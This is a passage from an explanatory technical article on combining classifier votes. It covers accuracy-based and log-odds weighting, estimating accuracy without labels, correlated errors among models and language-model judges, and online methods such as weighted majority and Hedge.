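| 100 of 100 | 0.50 | infinite | 4.62 |

Only the Bayesian weight distinguishes a record of nine out of ten from one of 90 out of 100. The choice of formula can also change the verdict. Suppose a classifier with a record of ten out of ten reports a fracture, and two with records of nine out of ten report none. The plug-in rule follows the classifier with the perfect record and reports a fracture. The other two formulas report no fracture. The weights total 0.8 to 0.5 against a fracture under accuracy minus one half, and 3.22 to 2.40 against under the Bayesian formula, which is equivalent to odds of 25 to 11.

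Weighting each member by its past accuracy minus one half works even with a single past case per member. A member that got its one case right has a weight of ½, and one that got it wrong has a weight of −½, which reverses its vote. With 100 independent members that are each right 75% of the time, the ensemble's error rate is at most 4.4% by Berend and Kontorovich's bound, and the actual rate is under 1%. But a majority vote, which needs no record, would be wrong less than once in a million cases. If the members are known to be better than a coin toss, equal weights are therefore better than weights based on one past case, which carries too little information to help.

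Berend and Kontorovich also describe a way to choose between the rules. The user estimates the committee potential (the measure of an ensemble's strength from the previous section) from the track records, and uses the plug-in rule only if the estimate is high enough. Otherwise the user uses accuracy minus one half, which loses little when accuracies are close to 50%. With five members and a 5% limit on the chance of being misled, the guarantee for this procedure requires 10,000 past cases per member and measured accuracies of about 96%.

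### Five simulated voters

Berend and Kontorovich compared the rules in simulations with five independent voters, all with track records of the same length, and averaged the results over 100,000 trials. In one experiment the voters' true accuracies were 0.5025, 0.5074, 0.7368, 0.7728 and 0.9997. These values came from their search for the worst case for weighting each voter by accuracy minus one half. It is best to follow the last voter, who is almost never wrong. A majority vote errs on about 13.5% of cases.

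With very short records, the Bayesian rule (with a = b = 1) did best, and the plug-in rule did worse than weighting by accuracy minus one half. With about 13 or more past cases per voter, the plug-in rule beat both. Perfect records explain much of the change. With five past cases, the voter with accuracy 0.7728 has a perfect record 28% of the time and so gets the same infinite weight as the star. If the two then disagree, the plug-in rule gives no answer, which the simulation counts as an error. With 13 cases, this voter has a perfect record only 3.5% of the time, while the star still has one 99.6% of the time.

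The Bayesian rule fell behind because its prior was a poor fit for these voters. When the star is right on all 13 cases, the rule gives it a weight of log(14/1) = 2.64. Two weaker voters who are right on 11 of 13 cases get log(12/3) = 1.39 each, so together they outvote the star.

In the other experiment, each trial drew the five voters' accuracies uniformly at random from 0 to 1. The plug-in rule needed about 60 past cases per voter to overtake accuracy minus one half, which surprised Berend and Kontorovich. The Bayesian rule was best throughout, as their theorem guarantees, because the accuracies followed the distribution it assumes. Few real ensembles are like this one, where on average half the voters are worse than a coin toss and a majority vote is right only 50% of the time. The figures of 13 and 60 therefore aren't general thresholds.

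When members are similarly accurate, weighting them by past error rates doesn't help, however long the track record. A majority vote was already optimal for the earlier five-member ensemble, with accuracies from 0.65 to 0.75. With ten past cases per member, there is a 15% chance that at least one member has a perfect record. The plug-in rule then follows that member alone, which is right at most 75% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the majority vote.

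### Why no rule is always best

Log-odds weights are optimal for every ensemble of independent two-class classifiers whose accuracies are known. When the accuracies have to be estimated, no rule is optimal for every ensemble, because different ensembles can produce the same track records but have different optimal decisions.

Suppose three classifiers were right on eight, seven and six of ten past cases. On a new case, the one with the best record says "yes" and the others say "no". Here are two sets of true accuracies that could lie behind these records:

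- If the true accuracies are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, these exact records have a 1.0% chance of occurring. The odds are then 4 to 1 that "yes" is right.
- If all three accuracies are 0.7, the chance of these records is 1.2%, and the odds are 7 to 3 that "no" is right.

A rule that uses only records and verdicts has to give the same answer in both situations, so it makes the worse choice in one of them. The Bayesian rule chooses an answer by assuming a prior probability for each set of accuracies. It has the lowest average error over that distribution, but another rule can still have a lower error on a particular ensemble, as the plug-in rule did in the simulation with the star voter.

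A sensible prior can be estimated from the members' own records. Suppose many classifiers, each tested on 100 cases, have an average accuracy of 80%, and their measured accuracies have a standard deviation of five percentage points. Sampling noise alone would produce a standard deviation of four points, so the true accuracies have a standard deviation of about √(5² − 4²) = 3 points. A beta prior with that average and spread has a ≈ 141 and b ≈ 35.

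With this prior, a member that got 88 of 100 cases right has a weight of log(229/47) = 1.58 instead of 1.99, and one that got 72 right has 1.22 instead of 0.94. This adjustment, called shrinkage, moves estimated weights part of the way towards equal weights. It can make the weighted vote identical to a majority vote, as in an ensemble of five whose weights all lie between 1.22 and 1.58, where any three members outvote the other two. Longer records would reduce the shrinkage, provided the members' accuracy stays the same over time.

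### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Track records normally require past cases with known answers. A reviewer of Berend and Kontorovich's paper called this a drawback, because some methods estimate accuracy from the verdicts alone. These methods rely on the tendency of accurate classifiers to agree with one another.

For example, suppose A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time on both classes, and their errors are independent. A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.72 + 0.02 = 74% of cases. A and C agree on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If p is a classifier's accuracy, doubling a pair's agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of the two classifiers' values of 2p − 1. This product is 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C. These three products are enough to find A's accuracy. A's value squared is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24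 = 0.64, so its value is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%.

The square root could also be −0.8. Three classifiers with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with each other exactly as often as three with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. The method therefore has to assume that most members are better than chance.

The standard method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated individual observers' error rates in patient records when the patient's true response was unknown. Their model has a table for each observer showing how often they give each answer for each true answer. The expectation-maximisation algorithm starts from rough guesses, uses the current tables to estimate how probable each answer is in each case, and then uses those probabilities to update the tables. It repeats these two steps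 until the estimates barely change.

Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, propose a simpler version for labels bought from many online workers:

1. Take a majority vote on every case and treat the results as the answers.
2. Score each worker by how often they agree with those answers.
3. Give each worker a weight of (number of classes × score) − 1, which for two classes is twice the score's margin over a coin toss.
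4. Vote again with these weights, and repeat from step 2 until the answers stop changing.

They avoid log-odds weights because noisy scores close to 0 or 1 would make the weights extreme. In their simulations, the log-odds version, the simple version and expectation-maximisation reached almost the same accuracy, and the simple version was by far the fastest.

### When agreement misleads

These methods can fail badly if the majority is often wrong. Suppose nobody knew the outcomes of the ten past loans in the first section, and we scored each classifier by how often it agreed with the majority.

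| Classifier | True accuracy | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| E | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The two best classifiers now have the lowest scores because the method penalizes them for being right on loans 1 and 2, where C, D and E were all wrong. Li and Yu's procedure gives C, D and E the highest weights, so the new vote matches the majority vote on every loan, and the procedure stops with the same two errors.

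Shared mistakes also distort accuracies calculated from pairwise agreement. If B and C tend to err on the same cases and so agree on 82% of all cases instead of 62%, the same arithmetic gives B an accuracy of 99%, C 83% and A 74%, even though A is the most accurate of the three.

Reweighting is safer with larger groups of workers whose errors are independent. Li and Yu prove that as the number of workers grows, the majority's error rate goes to zero if their average accuracy is better than random guessing, and to 100% if it is worse. With two classes, their guarantee for one round of reweighting requires an average accuracy of at least 94% for five workers, 68% for 20 and 57% for 100. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the method can also work at lower accuracies. More workers also mean more scores to estimate. With 400 cases, the guaranteed error rate improves up to about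 20 workers and then gets worse.

Another problem arises when a worker's accuracy varies from case to case. Li and Yu tested the methods on 159 photographs of faces, which 17 workers had sorted into genuine and posed smiles with an average accuracy of 65%. Expectation-maximisation did worse than a plain majority vote, mainly, Li and Yu thought, because some workers were good on one set of images and bad on the rest, while others were the reverse. Their simpler method did better, and on a five-class task of rating web search results it beat both of the other methods by at least four percentage points.

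The Dawid–Skene model also assumes that every case belongs to one of a fixed set of classes. *AGORA* (2026) proves that when an item's true quality varies continuously, as an essay's does, the model's scores have an error that more items can't remove. It adds that the error from estimating the tables matters most for small sets.

Weighting brings small gains when the classifiers are language models used as judges, a common modern application. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the Dawid–Skene method to nine models on four tasks with 1,000 cases each. On one task, the method was right 70.7% of the time, against 72.0% for a majority vote, which Kohli attributes to the judges' highly correlated errors. On another, it was right 89.5% of the time, against 88.7%, and on the other two the methods were within 0.1 points of each other. Differences this small are hard to distinguish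 from noise.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan found a more consistent benefit in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), which used six judges and 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled cases per task. Weights learned without the correct answers beat a majority vote by 82% to 80% at judging whether a passage answers a question, 72% to 69% at detecting toxic comments and 61% to 60% at checking summaries. They were seven or eight percentage points behind a model that also learned which judges tend to vote together.

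## What happens when classifiers make the same mistakes?

Because error-rate weights ignore which classifiers fail together, they can count the same evidence several times, however long the track records are.

### Three copies and two outsiders

Suppose five classifiers judge X-rays. Three are copies of one model that is right 70% of the time, so they always give the same verdict. The other two are each right 75% of the time, and they make mistakes independently of the copies and of each other.

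In a majority vote, the copies have three of the five votes and decide every case. The ensemble is right 70% of the time, which is worse than either outsider alone. Log-odds weights give each copy log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 and each outsider log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. The copies total 2.54 and the outsiders 2.20, so the copies still decide every case and the accuracy is still 70%. These weights use the exact accuracies, so estimation error does not explain the result.

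If we count the copies as one member, we have three independent classifiers, and a majority of them is right 82.5% of the time:

- All three right: 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.39375.
- The copied model and one outsider right: 2 × 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.2625.
- Only the two outsiders right: 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.16875.

The whole gain comes from the 21% of cases in which both outsiders disagree with the copies. The outsiders are right in about four out of five of these cases, but the copies outvote them.

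The copies also make the ensemble overconfident. When all five members predict a fracture, the log-odds weights imply odds of 114 to 1 that the bone is broken. The real odds are 21 to 1, so a false alarm is about five times as likely as the weights imply.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Exact copies are easy to spot, but most overlap is partial. The usual measure for verdicts is the error correlation, often written φ. For two classifiers with error rates e₁ and e₂, it is:

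φ = (share of cases both get wrong − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

If the two classifiers' errors were independent, both would be wrong at a rate of e₁e₂ and φ would be 0. The value of φ is 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same cases, and negative if their mistakes overlap less than they would by chance.

Among the ten past loans in the first section, C got three wrong and D got four wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 12% of loans, but both were wrong on 20%, so φ is 0.08/0.224 = 0.36. For A and C it is 0.51, because A's only mistake was also one of C's. Ten cases are far too few to estimate a correlation properly. φ can't reach 1 when two classifiers have different error rates. If one is wrong 10% of the time and the other 40%, φ is at most 0.41, even when the better one errs only on cases that the other also gets wrong.

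With several classes, two classifiers can both be wrong but give different answers, which splits the wrong votes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On 14,042 four-choice questions, pairs of models did so 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, did so 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

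Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for company. This may limit the benefit of error-rate weighting, which gives more weight to accurate classifiers, whose mistakes may overlap the most.

Shared mistakes can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

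### Why adding members stops helping

The effect of correlation is easiest to calculate for an average of numerical forecasts. Suppose K forecasters have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is K variances plus K(K − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by K² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

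Adding members shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. The table shows the variance of the average as a share of one member's variance.

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 60% | 73% |
| 5 | 20% | 36% | 52% | 68% |
| 9 | 11% | 29% | 47% | 64% |
| 20 | 5% | 24% | 43% | 62% |
| No limit | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

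At a correlation of 0.4, the first two extra members remove 40% of the variance, and the next 17 remove only another 17%.

By the same formula, K correlated members do as well as K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that can't exceed 1/ρ. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found such limits for forecasts with normally distributed errors and called them "remarkably low".

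Kohli applied the formula to the panel of nine language models from the previous section. Their average error correlation on one task was 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Five of these judges were already equivalent to 1.96, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the figure above 2.6. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 of the 1,000 cases, and that verdict was right only 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong.

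A panel with a small effective number of votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judges made from different models and prompts was worth about 2.6 independent votes, but it beat every judge in it.

Votes level off too, even with the best possible rule for combining them. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assume that each model has a hidden score on each case, made up of a part that all the models share and a part of its own. The model errs when the score falls below a threshold. With unlimited members of equal error rate e and equal correlation ρ between scores, the ensemble's error rate is N(N⁻¹(e)/√ρ), where N is the cumulative normal distribution. If each member is wrong 25% of the time and ρ is 0.55, the error rate never falls below 18%. (This ρ is higher than the φ of the resulting verdicts.)

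### A panel of three small judges

In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested whether small language models can judge if another model's answer is correct. Each of the 16 judges was given the question, a reference answer and the other model's reasoning, and made 64,824 judgments on mathematics, science and general reasoning. Laddha and colleagues then tested majority voting in all ten possible panels of three drawn from the five most accurate judges.

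The ten panels scored between 88.82% and 89.61%, and the best single judge, Phi-4, scored 89.55%. The best panel's gain of 0.06 points over Phi-4 is about 39 of 64,824 judgments, or half the standard error. A gain that small could easily be chance, especially for the best of ten panels.

If the three judges in the best panel had made independent errors, the panel would have been right about 96.8% of the time. Laddha and colleagues attribute its lower accuracy to errors the top judges shared. Some of these shared errors may instead come from the answer key, since a program decided which answers were correct. If the program mislabels a case, good judges will all appear to be wrong on it. That could explain why all five judges scored between 79.4% and 79.7% on the hardest task, although they could see the reference answer.

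### Is more disagreement better?

Shared mistakes do harm, so an ensemble may benefit from diversity, meaning disagreement among its members. Krogh and Vedelsby proved in 1994 that when numerical forecasts are averaged, the squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus the average squared distance between the members and their average, which measures their disagreement. If two forecasts are 8 and 14 and the outcome is 10, their average of 11 has a squared error of 1. The members' squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10, and both forecasts are 3 away from 11, so the formula gives 10 − 9 = 1.

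Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extend this result to other measures of error but argue against maximising diversity. Making the members disagree more usually changes their individual errors too, so the two effects have to be balanced. For right-or-wrong verdicts, they find that disagreement can't simply be subtracted from the members' average error, and that its effect depends on the correct answers.

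The table shows why, using three classifiers that each get six of ten cases right.

| Pattern of mistakes | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Error correlation | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 60% |
| Spread out | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | 90% |
| In pairs | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.17 | 40% |

A majority vote of three needs only two right votes, so a third is unnecessary and a single right vote has no effect. In the last row, any two members disagree on 40% of cases, yet the vote is less accurate than if all three were identical. Weighting by error rates gives the same result as equal weighting here, because the members are equally accurate. A rule fitted to their joint record could get all ten cases right by following the lone dissenter whenever there is one, which no set of positive weights can do.

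Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten ways to measure diversity and doubted that they were much use for building ensembles. Some of the measures give the same score if every right answer is swapped for a wrong one and vice versa. For example, one gives its highest possible diversity score to three classifiers when two are always right and the third is always wrong, which makes the majority vote always right. It gives the same score when two are always wrong and the third is always right, which makes the majority vote always wrong.

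### Dropping duplicates and weighing contributions

The simplest remedy is to find classifiers that are nearly copies of each other, then keep one or have them share a single vote. In the X-ray example, giving each copy a third of a vote restores the 82.5%. Comparing the classifiers' verdicts doesn't require known answers, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) notes that querying language models costs little compared with having people label cases.

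But accurate classifiers also agree often when their errors are independent. Two such classifiers with 95% accuracy give the same verdict on 90.5% of two-class cases. Distinguishing them from near-copies requires labelled cases. For Kohli's panel, the estimated number of independent votes stabilised after 200 to 300 labelled cases.

Judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes. The judges in *SynthAVE* had an average error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, but in Kohli's main task the gap was small, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each company reduced the panel's value from the equivalent of 2.2 independent votes to 1.9. Using a different type of judge may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between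 language models and decision models.

Another remedy is to weight each member by its contribution, which is how much worse the ensemble does without it. With log-odds weights, removing one of the three copies raises the accuracy from 70% to 82.5%, because the remaining two total 1.69 and no longer outvote the outsiders. Each copy therefore has a contribution of −12.5 points. Removing all three, however, gives an accuracy of only 75%, if a coin toss settles ties between the two outsiders. Because each contribution depends on the other members, the user has to remove one member at a time and recalculate.

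Measuring a classifier's contribution to the group also takes more data than measuring its error rate, because a single member usually changes few of the group's answers. When Kohli removed each judge in turn, the group's accuracy rose in six of nine cases. The largest gain was 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 2.6 from 1,000 labelled cases. This estimate is probably slightly too high because it is the largest of nine.

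### Modelling joint errors

The most complete remedy is to estimate how all the classifiers err together. Twelve two-class classifiers have 12 error rates and 66 pairwise correlations, but they can produce 4,096 different combinations of predictions. The best rule depends on which class is more likely for each combination.

Using only pairwise correlations keeps the number of estimates manageable. Kohli tried this by adapting the covariance weights used for numerical forecasts. Compared with a majority vote, accuracy rose by 1.4, 0.7 and 0.4 points on three tasks but fell by 2.5 points on the fourth. The judges' correlations may not have been stable enough to learn from 1,000 cases per task.

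Turkmen and colleagues use the joint record to choose which models to include instead of weighting them. They prove that if models err independently, the best group of a given size is the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, they start with the model whose verdicts give the most information about the right answer. They then repeatedly pick the model that adds the most information to the verdicts they already have, and an exact copy of a chosen model would add none.

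They tested this on 4,183 medical exam questions, turning each into two true-or-false statements, one with the correct answer and one with a wrong answer. They ran 12 language models on the resulting 8,366 statements. They used 80% of the statements to choose the models and learn the best verdict for each pattern, and tested on the other 20%. They averaged the results over five random splits, three settings for the randomness of the models' answers, and two runs of each.

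The best group of five, chosen by the information-based method, had an error rate of 16.3%, against 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The four most accurate models were all from OpenAI. Correlations between hidden scores were about 0.7 to 0.8 for models from the same family and about 0.4 to 0.5 across families. The information-based method chose two OpenAI models and then one each from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google, although the Google model was right only 72.9% of the time. In the run for which Turkmen and colleagues list the chosen models, GPT-5-chat alone had an error rate of 16.9%. Adding four models for their accuracy therefore made almost no difference, while adding four for their information lowered the error rate by a little over half a percentage point.

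A competing method that also penalised models for making similar predictions did worse, with an error rate of about 17.3%, because it selected weak models too early. One of the first three models it selected was right only 66.8% of the time.

On a general-knowledge test with 13 models, combining six models chosen by information gave an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate. Using all 13 raised the error rate to about 17.1%, above the best single model's 15.0%. Thirteen verdicts can form 8,192 patterns, but there were only 8,000 statements to learn from, so many patterns were rare or missing. On film reviews, where the models were 91% to 96% accurate and their average correlation was 0.90, the method gained little.

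### Epidemic models that fail together

Forecasting models built by different teams can still make similar errors if they use the same data. Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, studied models that forecast weekly COVID-19 cases for a US forecasting project between July 2020 and December 2022. The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.60. When they sorted the models into three clusters, the average correlation within clusters was 0.82, and with four clusters it was 0.91. Most models relied on the same few inputs, mainly counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths.

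Dudley and Eisenberg compare this with an earlier evaluation of 28 models that forecast deaths. The ensemble's error was 66% of that of a naive forecast that repeats the latest figure, while the best single model's was 67% and the median model's 87%. They calculate that 28 unbiased models with independent errors would reach 3%, even if each were only 5% better than the naive forecast. But they divide the error by 28, whereas averaging divides the variance by 28 and the typical error only by the square root of 28, about 5.3. The correct figure is about 18%, still far below 66%.

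The formula for correlated members comes much closer to what happened. If 28 models each have the median error of 87% and a correlation of 0.60, the formula gives their average an error of about 68%. The match is rough because the correlation comes from case forecasts and the errors from death forecasts.

Dudley and Eisenberg want forecasting projects to publish how much each model improves the ensemble, and to weight models by both accuracy and correlation. They also suggest first averaging the models within each cluster of similar ones, so that an approach doesn't dominate just because many teams use it. A less accurate model could then get more weight than a more accurate one that duplicates the rest, as long as it still beats the naive forecast. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the models share. The correlations can also change during an epidemic, so Dudley and Eisenberg recommend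 recalculating them over a moving window of recent forecasts.

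## What if error rates change over time?

A classifier's error rate can change too, for example when fraudsters invent new tricks or a company replaces the model behind a product. The track record then describes a classifier or a mix of cases that no longer exists. Kolter and Maloof (2007), in *Dynamic Weighted Majority*, describe a common form called concept drift, in which the right answers change. Their example is a system that sorts a professor's email, where the messages that count as important change with semesters and conference deadlines. Drift matters for the weights mainly when it affects some members more than others. If every member gets worse by a similar amount, the old weights still work about as well as before.

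### How much of the past should count?

The simplest response is to measure accuracy over a window of recent cases. A shorter window reflects changes sooner but gives a noisier estimate. For example, if a classifier's accuracy fell suddenly from 80% to 60% 25 cases ago, a 100-case window would still give an estimate of 75% on average. A 25-case window would give 60% on average, but with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

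| Window | Standard error at 80% accuracy | Average measured accuracy, 25 cases after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cases | 8.0 points | 60% |
| 50 cases | 5.7 points | 70% |
| 200 cases | 2.8 points | 77.5% |
| 500 cases | 1.8 points | 79% |

The 500-case window has the least noise and still puts the classifier 19 points too high.

If accuracy falls steadily at a known rate, we can calculate the best window. The average over the last m cases describes the classifier as it was about m/2 cases ago. For an 80% classifier that loses one point every 100 cases, the error from staleness is m/200 points and the standard error is 40/√m points. The combined root-mean-square error is smallest with a window of about 320 cases. If accuracy falls ten times as fast, the best window is about 70 cases, and the estimate is typically off by about six points. In practice nobody knows the rate beforehand, so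 choosing a window involves some guesswork.

Discounting is a smoother alternative that counts each case slightly less than the one after it. With a discount of 4% per case, the estimate is about as noisy as one from a 49-case window, but each case fades out instead of dropping out all at once. Bates and Granger proposed both methods for forecasts in 1969. In their review of forecast combination, Wang and colleagues warn that these schemes make the weights noisier and do quite poorly if the forecasters' errors are stable.

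### The weighted majority algorithm

Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, avoid estimating error rates altogether. Their method updates the weights after each case:

1. Give every classifier a weight of 1.
2. For a new case, add up the weights behind each class and pick the class with the larger total.
3. When the right answer arrives, multiply the weight of each classifier that was wrong by a fixed factor between 0 and 1, such as ½.
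4. Repeat from step 2 with the next case.

Their basic version changes the weights only when the ensemble itself errs, but the guarantee covers both versions. Here is the method applied to the first five of the ten past loans from the first section, in order, with a factor of ½.

| Loan | A | B | C | D | E | Weight behind the right answer | Weight behind the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
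| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.125 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.125 | 0.5 |

The ensemble gets loan 1 wrong, as a majority vote does. That mistake halves the weights of C, D and E, so A and B win the vote on loan 2. The ensemble also gets the last five loans right, for a total of nine out of ten. The error-rate weights in the first section also scored nine, but they used the outcomes of all ten loans, whereas here each vote uses only the outcomes of earlier loans. But the order of the loans helped. If they arrive in reverse order, the ensemble gets only eight right, the same as a majority vote.

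### The mistake bound

The method comes with a guarantee, and the proof is short. When the ensemble errs, at least half the total weight was behind the wrong answer. Halving that part reduces the total to at most three quarters of what it was. With n classifiers the total starts at n, so after M ensemble mistakes it is at most n × (¾)^M. If the best classifier has made m mistakes, its own weight is (½)^m, and the total can't be less than that. Solving for M gives:

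M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ n)

For any factor β, the bound is [ln n + m ln(1/β)] / ln(2/(1 + β)).

If the best of five classifiers makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, the ensemble makes at most 246. On the ten loans the bound is eight mistakes, which is a weak guarantee. But the bound assumes little. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012) point out in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* that the members can be correlated in any way, and that the sequence of outcomes can even depend on the current weights. The guarantee for log-odds weights, by contrast, requires independent errors and known, constant accuracies.

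A milder penalty lowers the multiple of the best member's mistakes in the ensemble's mistake bound from 2.41 towards 2, but no lower. Suppose one classifier always reports "yes", another always reports "no", and an opponent who can predict the ensemble's vote always sets the correct answer to the opposite. After 1,000 cases the ensemble has made 1,000 mistakes, while the better classifier has made at most 500. The same argument applies to any rule that doesn't use randomness to pick its answer.

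### Hedge

Choosing the answer at random, in proportion to the weights, removes the factor of two. If classifiers with three quarters of the weight predict "yes", the ensemble answers "yes" with probability ¾, so an opponent who knows the weights still can't know the answer in advance.

Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, extend this to any loss between 0 and 1 with an algorithm called Hedge. In their example, a gambler who keeps losing on horse races splits his stake among friends according to how well each is doing. After each race, Hedge multiplies each friend's weight by β raised to the power of that friend's loss, so a smaller loss reduces the weight less. The starting weights can be unequal if there is reason to trust some friends more.

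The guarantee limits the algorithm's regret, which is its total loss minus that of the member with the lowest total loss. With n members, T cases and a suitable β, the regret is at most √(2T ln n) + ln n.

With five members, this is 58 mistakes over 1,000 cases, or 5.8 percentage points of accuracy. Over 10,000 cases it is 1.8 points. The number of members matters much less than the number of cases. Going from five to 1,000 members raises the 58 mistakes only to 124. For numerical forecasts scored by squared error, the random choice is unnecessary, because the weighted average of the forecasts has the same guarantee once the errors are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

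### Following the best member

Hedge's guarantee is relative to the ensemble's best single member, but a vote is often meant to beat that member. With a fixed penalty factor, the weights move towards one member as cases accumulate. If one classifier errs on 10% of cases and another on 20%, a penalty factor of ½ typically gives the first twice the weight of the second after ten cases and about 1,000 times the weight after 100. Their log-odds weights are 2.20 and 1.39, a ratio of 1.6, however many cases arrive.

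This can reduce accuracy a lot when the members are similar in accuracy. The earlier ensemble with accuracies of 0.75, 0.72, 0.70, 0.68 and 0.65 is right 83.8% of the time under a majority vote. After 1,000 cases, the best member has on average made 30 fewer mistakes than the second best, which gives it about a billion times the weight. The ensemble then follows that member and is right 75% of the time. Liu and Etesami raise the same objection to EXP4, a related algorithm for cases where only the outcome of the chosen answer is visible. EXP4 converges to the best single expert, so it misses any gain from combining experts.

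Concentrating the weight helps when equal weights would do worse than the best member. In the X-ray example, where three copies of one model outvote two better models, weighted majority with a penalty of ½ ends up following one of the better models. It is then right 75% of the time, compared with 70% for a majority vote or log-odds weights. Having the copies share one vote is still more accurate.

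Unlimited penalties also make the method slow to respond to drift. Suppose A is right 90% of the time and B 60% for 1,000 cases, and then their accuracies swap. By then, B has made about 300 more mistakes than A. After the swap, A makes about 0.3 more mistakes per case than B, so B takes about another 1,000 cases to catch up.

Littlestone and Warmuth's solution is to stop cutting a member's weight once it is below a small share of the total. If this share is 5%, B's weight never falls below about 2.5% of the total, and B overtakes A about 18 cases after the swap. They prove that if the best member changes from one stretch of cases to the next, each change adds mistakes only in proportion to log n.

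Discounting old mistakes also limits how far apart the weights can get. With the 4% discount, the gap between the members with 10% and 20% error rates levels off at an average of 2.5 discounted mistakes, which gives the more accurate member about 5.7 times the weight of the other.

### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging behaves the same way. It weights each model by the probability, given the data so far, that the model is the true one. After each case, it multiplies a model's weight by the probability the model gave to what happened. If one model keeps giving the actual outcomes a probability of 0.6 and another keeps giving them 0.5, the first model's weight grows by a factor of 1.2 per case relative to the second's, and after 50 cases it is about 9,000 times as large.

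The connection with weighted majority is exact in a simple case. Suppose exactly one classifier is the true one, and random noise makes it wrong a third of the time. Each mistake then multiplies a classifier's odds of being the true one by (1/3)/(2/3) = ½, which is the penalty used above. Littlestone and Warmuth note that the Bayes-optimal classification algorithm is a special case of their algorithm.

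Bayesian model averaging spreads weight across models only to reflect doubt about which one is true. As data accumulates, that doubt disappears and the weight concentrates on one model. This makes sense if one of the models is true, but not if all of them are rough approximations that make different errors, because then averaging helps by letting those errors cancel. Akaike weights, which forecasters also use to combine models, similarly decline exponentially with a measure of how badly each model fits.

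### Ensembles for data streams

In the early 2000s, researchers built these ideas into ensembles for continuous streams of data, such as card payments. In *Mining Concept-Drifting Data Streams using Ensemble Classifiers*, Wang, Fan and colleagues point out that age is a poor guide to which data to discard. The newest data can resemble an old batch more than the one just before it, so no single window length works.

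One method splits the stream into chunks of 1,000 to 25,000 records, trains a new classifier on each chunk, and weights all the classifiers by their performance on the latest one. A classifier's error on a record is one minus the probability it gave to the right class, and its weight is the mean squared error of random guessing minus the classifier's own mean squared error. With two equally common classes, guessing has a mean squared error of 0.25, so a classifier with 0.06 gets a weight of 0.19, one with 0.20 gets 0.05, and any with 0.25 or more is left out. Because the weights are based on the latest chunk, an old classifier can regain its weight if old conditions return. The newest classifier was trained on that chunk, so its weight comes from cross-validation.

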